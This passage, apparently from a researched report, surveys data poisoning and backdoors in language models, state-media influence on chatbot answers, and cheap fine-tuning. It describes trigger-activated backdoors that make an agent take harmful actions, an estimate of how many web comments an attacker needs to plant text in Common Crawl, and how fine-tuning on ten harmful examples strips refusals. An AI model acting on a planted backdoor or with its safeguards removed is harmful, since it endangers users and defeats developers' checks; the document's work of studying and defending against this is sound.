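Simple theory predicts that the exponent a equals 2. A small share of poison, ε, moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near the best weights for clean text the error rises with the square of that distance. A tenth of the poison should therefore do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples carrying much of the useful information in the data. For an attacker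 who wants to make a model worse at everything, the share of poisoned text is therefore a natural measure, and a few hundred documents would achieve very little.

The table compares experiments with roughly similar amounts of planted text. The models differ in size, so only the large differences are informative.

| Intended effect | Training text | Planted text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | Reliable; no realistic post-training |
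| Gibberish after a trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 billion tokens | 1,000,000 tokens | Survived post-training |
| Harmful action after a trigger (Hu and colleagues) | 100 billion tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1.4 per cent of prompts after post-training |
| Preference for a company, no trigger (Graf and colleagues) | 52 billion tokens | 520,000 tokens | Up 11 points before post-training, 2 points after |

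A lone poisoner could write half a million tokens, about the length of four or five novels, but would gain little influence over opinions. An institution that supplies much of the text on a subject in some language can have much more influence, and state media can have that effect without anyone intending to poison a model.

### Getting into the training data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the planted text directly into the training data. A real attacker would first have to get it into the data the developer uses. Anthropic argues that this was always the main limit on attackers, more than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

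Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text in public comment sections. They simulated the process on copies of web pages and posted nothing on real sites. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, 3.4 per cent had comments. When software reduced those pages to plain text, 72 per cent of the inserted comments survived. The filters that the makers of Olmo 3 used then removed most of the rest. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols let 29 per cent of the pages through, language checks 40 per cent of those, and a quality score 47 per cent of what remained, which leaves 5.5 per cent. Together:

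0.034 × 0.72 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, because the same comment on two different pages doesn't make the pages duplicates. The same text in advertisements never reached the dataset, because the archive's copies of pages don't include that text.

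Graf and colleagues think such a campaign is feasible with automation, but their estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. Many sites block automated comments in ways that the copies don't show, and other developers filter differently. The test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 250-document study were more than 30 times as long. If the total amount of text matters, an attacker would need more than six million attempts to match the total in that study.

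Graf and colleagues expect planted text to be a bigger problem in languages with little text on the web, because the same amount of it makes up a larger share of the total. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they examined were easier to alter than the English one. A language like Ruritanian may have fewer pages to choose from and fewer volunteer editors to notice vandalism.

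### What developers can do

Because poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents, a filter has to keep the number that get through below that threshold. If 250 planted documents reach the filter and it removes 60 per cent of them, 100 remain, which was too few at every model size in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But if 25,000 reach it, a filter that removes 99 per cent still lets 250 through. Developers therefore benefit from making it harder to plant text, as well as from detecting it afterwards.

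Some of these weaknesses can be fixed. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six picture collections added digital fingerprints, which let a downloader reject any file that has changed since the collection was made. The check also rejects files with harmless changes. In one older collection, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed delaying each copy by a day to give editors time to correct it, and estimated that this would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from a page's main text and give less weight to pages where anyone can post.

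Filters that look for poisoned examples have a mixed record. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for collections of captioned pictures, looks for groups of examples that share a suspicious pattern. It suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations while keeping more clean data than some competing methods. But it can also discard harmless examples from a clean collection, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to adapt. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of four kinds of filter on 100 poisoned examples that resembled the 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples around them. Most configurations of the filters caught none of the poisoned examples.

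Opinions are especially hard to filter. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on their fine-tuning data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One defence, a language model given the attack's method and target, flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. Having another model paraphrase every answer weakened the effect in many cases but didn't remove it. Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting, which some developers use to produce cleaner training text. It removed the odd strings that a gibberish attack relies on, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies kept their meaning.

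Developers can also limit the damage after training. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs and requiring a person's approval for risky ones. These safeguards work even if nobody has found the backdoor. No such check exists for a slanted answer about Ruritania, because the answer itself is the harm and filtering it would require knowing which view is correct.

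## How state media reach the answers of commercial chatbots

A government that directs its country's press can publish far more text than a lone attacker poisoning training data, and that text can reach a chatbot's answers through training or search.

The fullest evidence on training comes from six studies by Waight and colleagues. Five are about China, where the researchers could link newspaper articles to government scripts.

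### Government text in Chinese training data

China's central authorities direct newspapers to print certain articles from a script. In earlier work, Waight and colleagues identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 as scripted. They then added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought with officially approved material. In the first study, they looked for wording from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from the web archive Common Crawl.

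They broke each document into sequences of five consecutive words and compared documents by cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula is:

similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

Two documents with 500 sequences each, 100 of them shared, score 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2, which the researchers used as their threshold for a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs scoring just above this threshold. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

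About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text, matched the state's text. The rate was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, at 3.28 to 23.98 per cent depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather were close to the average. The team points out that the matching documents make up 41 times as much of the dataset as Chinese Wikipedia's own pages. That overstates the gap, because it counts copies of the state's text but not copies of Wikipedia's. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to one.

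Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest repeated the state's wording elsewhere, so a developer that blocked every official site would still collect most of these documents.

Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated articles and gave each model the first ten words. They counted a phrase as memorised if the edit distance between the model's continuation and the original was below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is an exact copy. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as many as from a comparison set of common phrases from the Chinese web. The models had very probably seen the state's text in training, but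 the test can't show where, since foreign newspapers that quote Chinese communiqués also spread their wording.

### From text to favourable answers

A model could memorise slogans without its answers shifting towards the opinions in them. To test for such a shift, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They used up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers on similar topics, and ordinary Chinese web text. After every 6,400 documents they saved a copy of the model, trained it on English examples to hold a conversation, and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a model without the extra pretraining.

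After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese nearly 80 per cent of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democracy. The model trained on ordinary web text still described China as autocratic, and the one trained on unscripted news answered no but described the system as a hybrid.

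All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable on average, so some of the effect comes from Chinese writing in general. Scripted news had the largest effect. Answers in other languages also became more favourable, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less so in English.

This change in the model's answers survived post-training, whereas the preferences for companies that Graf and colleagues planted mostly did not. But the post-training was in English, and a commercial developer's would be far more extensive. The scripted articles also came at the end of pretraining, when text has the most influence on the weights, and the training data contained little other Chinese text to dilute their effect. Waight and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, and they don't know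 how closely it resembles commercial training.

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so in the fourth study they compared answers across languages. A model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so if state media influence it, its Chinese answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government than its English ones. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated one answer of each pair, so that raters saw both in the same language and didn't know which came from the Chinese prompt. Nine research assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions about other subjects they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

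Tests with a language model as the judge gave similar results for four commercial models.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8 per cent |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 per cent |
| Claude Opus | 88.2 per cent |

The larger model from each company had the wider gap, so scale alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1, whose developer must comply with Chinese law, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of prompts in both languages. This is roughly consistent with direct control affecting a model in every language, while influence through web text depends on the language of the question.

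A gap between languages may also arise because Chinese people write more warmly about their own country, or because a model adjusts its answers for users who appear to be Chinese. In Chinese, however, several of the models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, with no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. This result fits state media better, because a press that follows the government's foreign policy might explain favourable answers about North Korea, which patriotism wouldn't.

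The fifth study repeated the test with questions that people had asked outside the experiment. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The Chinese answers were again more favourable. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, half were for help writing something for school or work, and 30 per cent were for information or an opinion. A student could therefore hand in an essay containing the government's phrasing without knowing where it came from.

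### Thirty-seven countries and newer models

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their national language, so each government has an unusually strong influence on what people write in that language. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

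The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its national language was more favourable than the English one. In the freest countries, it was about as favourable as the English answer or slightly less so. The pattern didn't appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so it isn't just that some languages produce more flattering answers about everything. It also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison, except in one model when the comparison was with Chinese.

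This evidence is correlational, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Some have less text online, which could make a model's answers less reliable in general. People who fear punishment also write cautiously on forums and blogs, so a model could learn from their posts, as well as from newspapers, to avoid criticising the government. That would still be government influence, but blocking state media wouldn't remove it.

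A smaller test in the paper's supplement suggests that the effect extends beyond governments' political messages. The team looked at how models answered questions about vaccination in countries with different official schedules, and concluded that public health institutions can also influence models, especially through languages spoken mostly in one country.

The researchers ran the main tests between November 2023 and February 2025, and the companies had largely retired the tested models by publication. The team therefore repeated the memorisation test, the comparison between Chinese and English, and the study of 37 countries. The project site's *Cross-National Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Their answers still favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. In the new memorisation test, the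 models completed state-coordinated phrases much more often than the older models had.

The reruns left out questions that a model refused to answer, whereas the original paper sent refusals to the judge like any other response. This matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's result therefore covers only the subjects on which it gave answers. The team did not rerun the experiment that added state media to a model's training on the newest systems, so the evidence that such text causes favourable answers, rather than merely accompanying them, still comes from Llama 2 and a replication on Llama 3.1.

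Developers could hide the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers it, but Waight and colleagues note that the influence would remain. English-language training data also contain state media, because many governments publish in English for foreign readers.

### Publishers that leave the open web

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much state media public training data contains. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, came out in October 2026 and contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. The articles come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of filtered web pages for training models. State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, supplied the list of outlets and classified each as independent, like the BBC, or controlled, like Russia's RT.

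In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, state media of both kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all pages. Multiplying the figures shows what changed:

2013: 0.36 × 0.39 ≈ 0.14 per cent controlled, and 0.22 per cent independent

2025: 0.19 × 0.93 ≈ 0.18 per cent controlled, and 0.01 per cent independent

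As a share of the whole collection, controlled outlets grew only modestly between those two years, while independent public broadcasters almost disappeared. Li and colleagues found two abrupt shifts. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and from late 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold. The researchers attribute the fall to publishers opting out of web crawlers, which collect pages automatically.

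A publisher can opt out of AI crawling with a file on its website that lists which pages crawlers may visit. Many news organisations have done so because AI companies collected their work without paying, and some have gone to court. State outlets have less reason to object, since they don't depend on subscriptions and want people to read their message. Opting out is reasonable for each publisher, but when many do it, state media make up a larger share of the news that crawlers can collect. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about news in general, that uneven blocking may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content.

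The figure of 93 per cent covers only state media, not private newspapers, and it depends on how the outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, moved from independent to controlled. Under those labels, the United States has about 9.2 million pages from controlled outlets in the English data, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 per cent, which is still a very large change. Commercial developers may also have a better mixture of sources than the public collections, because they can pay publishers for access, as OpenAI does with the Associated Press.

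State media matter far more in some smaller languages, where there is less other text to dilute them.

| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Part of that from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 per cent | 58.5 per cent |
| Belarusian | 7.8 per cent | 59.9 per cent |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7 per cent | 0 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 per cent | 95.5 per cent |
| Hausa | 7.0 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
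| Khmer | 6.8 per cent | 85.1 per cent |
| Māori | 6.8 per cent | 0 |
| Arabic | 5.3 per cent | 83.3 per cent |

A high share of state-media text does not by itself indicate propaganda. Norway's and New Zealand's public broadcasters supply a good deal of the text in Nynorsk and Māori, and models would probably be worse at both languages without it. The shares labelled "controlled" for Uyghur and Belarusian include text from broadcasters funded by the United States, as well as from outlets controlled by Beijing and Minsk. In Khmer and Serbian, though, most of the state-media text comes from outlets under government control.

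For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of only 0.2 per cent, while Waight and colleagues reported 1.64 per cent. The figures differ mostly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the state outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues looked for state media wording on any site. If only 12 per cent of the matching pages were on government or news sites, those pages would make up 0.2 per cent of the Chinese text. This close agreement is partly luck, because the datasets and lists of outlets differ, but it suggests that counts based on web addresses miss most of the state's reach where websites copy freely from one another.

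### Influence through search

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when a model consults state media while answering. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them. The choice of documents might matter because outlets describe the same territory differently. For example, Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it. The researchers also had far more English articles from controlled Russian outlets than from Ukrainian ones (215,984 and 4,066 after removing duplicates).

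Four models answered the questions under different conditions. In one, a question in Russian came with articles from Russian state outlets only, and a question in Ukrainian with articles from Ukrainian ones. In another, every question came with articles from a pool of all the claimants' media. For comparison, the models also answered with Wikipedia articles and with no documents. The researchers measured how much a model's answers changed with the language of the question, and how often its English answer agreed with Wikipedia about who controls a territory.

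Articles from one country's media shifted the answers towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles that governments publish in English for foreigners, even when the question was in another language. For two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the measure of bias between languages exceeded 100 per cent. English-language state media may be more one-sided than what the same outlets publish at home, or models may be more easily influenced by English text, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

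With the mixed pool, the models gave more consistent answers across languages but agreed with Wikipedia least often. Wikipedia articles raised that agreement in seven of eight comparisons, while state media lowered it in eight of 16 and raised it in two. The test was a severe case, since an ordinary search tool would also return other newspapers and reference works. The models were also old by 2026, and Li and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer ones.

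*AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) reports a test of commercial chatbots with ordinary web search. In October and November 2025, Siskind's think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan and told them to cite their sources. State-aligned outlets appeared in 57 per cent of the answers. Most of that result comes from one outlet, Qatar's Al Jazeera. Siskind reports that the models directed users to it 52 per cent of the time. The think tank's own experts decided which outlets counted as state-aligned, but State Media Monitor also classifies Al Jazeera as state-controlled.

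A chatbot can also cite an outlet without taking its side. Siskind notes that the answers were often more balanced than the sources they linked to, and that even answers to questions slanted in Israel's favour cited Al Jazeera 65 per cent of the time. She attributes the pattern mainly to access. Al Jazeera has more than a million free articles and lets search bots in, whereas a survey by the public relations firm BuzzStream found that 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. The publishers that withdrew from training data have largely withdrawn from chatbots' search results as well.

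### The Pravda network

Several organisations think that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is aimed mainly at chatbots rather than at human readers. The network had about 150 sites in early 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Pulse-Z, other researchers put it at about 6,000 articles a day that year, or 2.2 million in total, and later found days with as many as 23,000.

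Few people seem to read these sites. According to The Decoder, one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The main reason to think that the network writes for machines is that it publishes so much for so few readers. The American Sunlight Project calls this tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that by spreading their narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people in Moscow had the idea, but not that the network's owners built it for that purpose.

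NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested whether the tactic works on ten leading chatbots, using 15 false stories that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's breakdown, they debunked the story in 48 per cent of cases and gave no clear answer in 18 per cent.

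Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for sorting answers, and for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. On 22 April 2025 they ran their own test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They put 13 prompts to each chatbot in four separate sessions in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8 per cent), almost all of them from Copilot, and only four answers used the links to support the false claim.

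Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that has to find something on such a subject will cite whatever exists. All 34 links came in response to narrow questions, 14 of them to prompts taken from NewsGuard and 20 to prompts the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. If the network had changed the models more generally, one would expect it to appear in answers to broad questions about the war too.

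This explains well how the links get into the answers, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. An article in Lawfare points out that propagandists can exploit data voids by repeating an invented story on many fringe sites until a chatbot finds nothing else. A false story about a laboratory that doesn't exist creates its own void, because no serious newspaper has had reason to write about it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. The dispute is therefore more about how often ordinary users would ask a question that brings up the network's claim than about whether the network can place it in an answer.

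The gap between 33 and 5 per cent has several possible causes. The two tests used different questions and some different chatbots, and the second took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, which gave companies time to block the sites. Thirteen English prompts on a single day are also too few to give a reliable rate. Siskind later tested ordinary questions and still found Pravda or the Russian state agency TASS among the sources for 20 per cent of neutral questions about Ukraine. When asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited a Pravda site that didn't appear in the first 100 results of a Google search. Casualty figures aren't an obscure subject, so data voids can't explain every such citation.

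These tests mainly concern search, where a company can block a site as soon as it learns of the problem. Text that has entered the training data is harder to deal with. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each release of the archive has roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only 0.002 per cent of it. But they could still be most of the available text on a subject such as an alleged laboratory.

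Nobody has yet shown that a model absorbed these pages. DFRLab looked for traces of propaganda in the base model Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening sentences of known articles. The model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the lab tested other operations instead. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article of January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. The model could not have learned the text of many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, from the archive, because those pages load their text with a script that the archive's crawler doesn't run.

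DFRLab concludes that success varies greatly and often depends on chance. It cites the 250-document result, but changing what a model says about Ukraine is probably harder than making it produce gibberish. A propagandist can also reach the training data through sites that developers trust more. An earlier investigation by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts.

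### Filtering the training data

Some developers have begun to remove this material before training. The Latvian company Tilde did so for TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), Tilde first discarded every page from sites on public and private blacklists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. When it examined the remaining Russian text, it still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda, as one would expect if websites copy the state's wording.

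They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics with a statistical method that groups texts by shared words. They deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. To their knowledge, no developer had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before.

The second step can catch copies that a blacklist misses, but it removes text because of its subject, regardless of the opinion it expresses. It is as likely to remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war as a government statement. The model then has less Russian text from any side on these subjects, so its answers about them must depend more on what it learned in other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues justify filtering partly with NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of answers,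 but filtering does not stop a business that connects TildeOpen to a search service from retrieving the network's pages.

A model made for one country may not share that country's view in every language. *Friend or Foe* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users on Russian disinformation. In Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted the disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. This is the opposite of what one would expect from their intended users, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more text in a language always brings more of its government's opinions. A Ukrainian ministry that adopted such a model and tested it only in Ukrainian could miss this weakness, which matters because many people in Ukraine also speak Russian.

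## How cheaply fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour

A ministry or newspaper that dislikes what a model learned from the web can fine-tune it on examples of the answers it wants, instead of training a new one. To do this, it must hold the model's weights or buy the service from someone who does. The computing can cost less than ten dollars for a small model, but it is harder to change only the intended behaviour.

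### What happens to the weights

Fine-tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining. Each example usually pairs a question with the desired answer, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that the tokens of that answer become more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, express this as a search for the change Δθ to the weights θ that makes the following sum over all the examples as small as possible:

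Σ −log p(answer | system prompt and question; θ + Δθ)

The sum covers only the questions in the dataset. Fine-tuning may also change the model's answers to other questions, and whoever does it has to test the model to find out.

In full fine-tuning, Δθ has a separate number for every weight. Training GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, this way took 1.2 terabytes of chip memory, and every adapted version was another 350-gigabyte file. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less memory and storage because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

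A model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If a layer takes in k numbers and puts out d, its matrix W has d rows and k columns. Apart from a scaling factor, LoRA replaces W with

W + BA

where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. A condenses the k incoming numbers into r, and B spreads those r numbers over the d outputs. B consists of zeros at first, so the model starts out behaving exactly as before. Together the two thin matrices hold r(d + k) numbers. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, the totals are:

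Full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many

In exchange for this saving, the addition can respond to only 16 combinations of the 4,096 incoming numbers, which is enough for many tasks. With GPT-3, an r of one or two was enough, although the full matrix would have allowed 12,288. In one set-up, the file for each adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A company could therefore store GPT-3 and a hundred adaptations in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, which makes it practical to serve many customers from one copy of a model.

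Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning from the small and medium-sized datasets typical of post-training, if it is applied to all of a model's layers. The company, which sells LoRA training, also reports that LoRA learns less efficiently once a dataset exceeds the capacity of the thin matrices it trains.

According to the company's figures, a neural network can store about two bits per weight, and memorising ordinary text takes about one bit per token. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a LoRA with r = 16 has about 44 million weights, so it could hold roughly 88 million bits. A dataset of 10 million tokens fits easily, but 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text would need about 170,000 times that capacity. LoRA is therefore a cheap way to change how a model uses what it has learned, but it can't replace pretraining.

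LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when they perform equally well on the training task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures. Two versions of a model with the same score could therefore differ on tasks that nobody tested.

### What it costs

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so for a given model only the tokens matter. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. Fine-tuning one of them on 10 million takes a tiny fraction of the original computation:

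10 million ÷ 15 trillion = 1/1,500,000

LoRA takes about two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning, because it doesn't calculate an update for each original weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, that would take 21 minutes on one chip and cost about 70 cents. LoRA would take 14 minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

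Commercial services charge a little more than that. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced that the company had dropped the waiting list for its fine-tuning service and opened it to everyone. The table's prices for open-weight models come from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, and the price for GPT-4.1, a closed model, comes from OpenAI's *Pricing*, as of September 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a later version of Moonshot's K3.

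| Model | Number of weights | Price per million training tokens | Price of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $4.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | $0.737 | $7.37 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | $14.58 | $145.80 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32 | $320 |
| GPT-4.1 | Not public | $25 | $250 |

Ten million tokens is enough for two passes through 5,000 newspaper articles of 1,000 tokens each. Grok 4's training run cost xAI an estimated $490 million, which would pay for about 1.5 million fine-tuning jobs of this size on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

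Many fine-tuning projects need little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The main expense is then people's time. If an expert takes 15 minutes to write each answer, 500 answers take 125 hours, and somebody still has to test the result. A newspaper in Ruritania could afford the computing without much difficulty, but it might struggle to find editors who agree on 500 answers.

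### Safeguards

Refusals are among the easiest behaviours to weaken by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 Chat, both leading models in 2023. They wrote 330 requests in 11 categories that the two companies' rules prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. After fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, both models complied with most of the requests, although their developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train them to refuse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo this way cost less than $0.20.

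The change affected requests quite unlike the fine-tuning examples. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, concludes that the training mostly removed a restraint and did not teach the models anything new. That would explain why so few examples were enough, since the knowledge was already in the weights and post-training had only made the models unlikely to use it.

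Ordinary data also weakened refusals, though less. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on popular datasets used to improve helpfulness, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. They may partly forget their earlier training, or repeated practice at being helpful may make them less likely to refuse. Either way, a company that adapts a chatbot for secondary schools could weaken its safeguards without noticing, because the chatbot might still answer every chemistry homework question correctly.

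A later paper, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), used 150 fine-tuned versions of two models to study how reliable such measurements are. It found that fine-tuning also makes the results of safety tests less consistent, so a single test of a fine-tuned model is weak evidence that its safeguards are intact.

Weaker refusals matter more in a model that knows more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measured this with Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They multiplied each model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by the share of dangerous requests it complied with, and compared the product with and without safeguards. If removing safeguards raises compliance from 10 to 90 per cent, the product rises from 0.04 to 0.36 for a model with 40 per cent accuracy, and from 0.07 to 0.63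 for one with 70 per cent. The researchers found that this gap widened with model size. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a rough measure of what someone could do with a model's help, so the trend is more informative than the values. The trend also explains why some developers are working on safeguards that resist fine-tuning.

### Political opinions

Fine-tuning can shift a model's political opinions on many subjects, as well as a single habit such as refusal. Kai Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, found that a small number of politically slanted examples noticeably changed models' ideology. The slant also spread from the topic used in training to unrelated topics.

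This helps someone who wants a partisan chatbot, since they don't need to write examples on every issue, but it makes it harder to change only one opinion. A newspaper might want its chatbot to take the paper's line on Ruritania's electoral law and stay neutral on everything else, but examples about the law could also tilt the chatbot's answers on taxes. Similarly, when Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state news, the training also affected its answers in other languages.

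A model may not need fine-tuning to write in a political voice. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave four small models descriptions of eight characters, such as an aggressive and sarcastic person on the far right. The models then wrote 11,520 replies in character to 180 Reddit discussions. The whole experiment ran on ordinary hardware. The content of the replies depended more on the character description than on the choice of model, and the models expressed their assigned ideology more strongly when they had to answer an opposing argument. One of the four models also did all the scoring, so human readers need to check the results.

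Olejnik's characters only had to produce a few sentences at a time. Giving a general chatbot a consistent outlook is harder, and Musk's attempts to do so through Grok's system prompt had erratic results.

### Persuasion

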